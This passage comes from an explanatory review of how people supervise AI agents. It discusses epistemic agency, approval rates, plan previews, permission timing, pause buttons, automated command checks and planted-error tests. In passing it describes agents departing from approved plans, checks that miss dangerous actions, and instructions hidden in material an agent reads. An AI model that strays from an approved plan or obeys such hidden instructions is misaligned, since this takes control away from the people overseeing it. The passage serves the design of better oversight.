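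Mitchell and colleagues mainly discuss the ability to form one's own judgement, which some researchers call epistemic agency. A person could lose that ability and still feel in control, or keep it while feeling little control. Much of their evidence comes from uses of AI other than supervising agents, such as writing essays. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise.

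Dissanayake's experiment offers limited evidence on both the decline and the adaptation. Participants who used agents more often were neither better nor worse at correcting silent defects. Advanced programmers corrected 57% of them, compared with 17% for beginners. This supports the view that supervisors need expertise, but a single session with 36 people cannot show whether using agents gradually reduces that expertise.

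Other researchers place less weight on the supervisor's state of mind. Baum and colleagues imagine a research leader whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. If she approved every reply, she would gain little from delegating. They propose that she set rules in advance, including which messages the agent must pass to her, then inspect its work and revise the rules. On their account, she is answerable for what the agent does because she had the chance to take precautions, even if she was not at fault and felt nothing when it acted.

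In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) emphasise evidence, timely intervention and the means to repair damage. They examined 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers. Of these, 37 clearly described the monitoring records, but only 6 clearly described where a person or rule could stop the agent, and only 2 clearly described how to recover from a wrong action. Developers may have controls that they do not describe publicly, so these counts do not show how many agents lack them.

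People who run agents themselves often think about control in similar terms. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) found in *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* that in early 2026, discussion in a Reddit community for users of one agent framework centred on permissions, limits and ways to undo changes.

The case for limiting agents and being able to stop them is currently stronger than the case for raising the supervisor's sense of agency, because anyone can test whether a limit blocks an action, whereas no study has shown that a greater sense of agency improves the supervision of an agent. But limits still require capable people to foresee what the agent should not do and to answer when it passes a decision back. If Mitchell and colleagues are right about declining skills, people will get worse at both over time.

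An experiment could test directly whether a sense of agency helps people supervise AI agents. Two groups of programmers would use the same agent, with the same ability to inspect, stop and change its work. For one group, the agent's progress messages would refer to the programmer's own instructions, to make the work feel more like theirs. If that group gave higher agency ratings, catching more silent defects would suggest that the feeling has practical value, while catching fewer would suggest that the messages made people overconfident.

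### Plans, permission requests and pauses

A plan preview gives the supervisor actual control if she can change the plan and the agent keeps to it. Several of Dhanorkar's developers relied on the agent keeping to the plan without checking that it did. If the agent departs from the plan, her approval controls only the steps it followed, but she may feel just as much in control. Advance messages increased the sense of agency in aircraft tasks, and a plan preview might do the same even when the agent later ignores the plan. A designer could reduce this risk by having separate software compare each action with the approved plan and stop the agent when they differ.

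A permission request gives the supervisor a real veto if the agent waits for an answer and the answer comes before any lasting consequence. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a request comes too late if it appears after the agent has made a payment or sent a message. Such a request could still make the user feel consulted.

Even a well-timed veto is useful only if the person refuses the right actions, and the 93% approval rate doesn't show whether users do. A person who refused 7% of requests at random would stop only 7% of the harmful ones, while someone who refused just as many but always chose harmful ones might stop them all.

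Agents can probably help their supervisors by asking less often and giving better information. Tang's participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it, for example before placing an order. Yet in the five tasks where Operator had stopped to ask when working alone, they avoided only about half of the manipulations. A request to accept terms is little help if the person doesn't know which term matters. Mitchell and colleagues suggest requiring explicit approval for consequential actions, offering alternatives at that point, and grouping related changes so that the user can judge them together.

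An automated check may make the work safer while reducing the supervisor's actual control, because the software makes decisions she used to make. Anthropic says that in its own tests, its check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it would still have failed to prevent the dangerous action in 11% of cases. He worries more about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads. A user who believes the software checks everything might feel safe and stop looking for such attacks.

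A pause button gives a supervisor actual control only over actions the agent has not yet taken. If the agent acts every five seconds and she needs 20 seconds to notice a problem, understand it and press the button, the agent will take about four more actions in the meantime. A pause before each irreversible step would protect her better, as long as the agent waits for her answer. If it resumes by itself after ten seconds, she can veto the step only if she is watching. An undo function can give her control after some actions, but not after a message has been sent.

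Some measures aim to help people use the control they already have. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, which should make them less easily swayed by it. This may help users notice when they disagree, though it gives them no new power to stop the agent. Users may not like this step, because early evidence suggests that people prefer systems that do less to discourage overreliance.

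Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the supervisor catches. They warn that employers could misuse such tests to monitor staff. The tests would still make it possible to compare interfaces directly. If supervisors rated their control higher with a plan preview but caught no more of the planted errors, the preview would have changed how they felt without improving their supervision.
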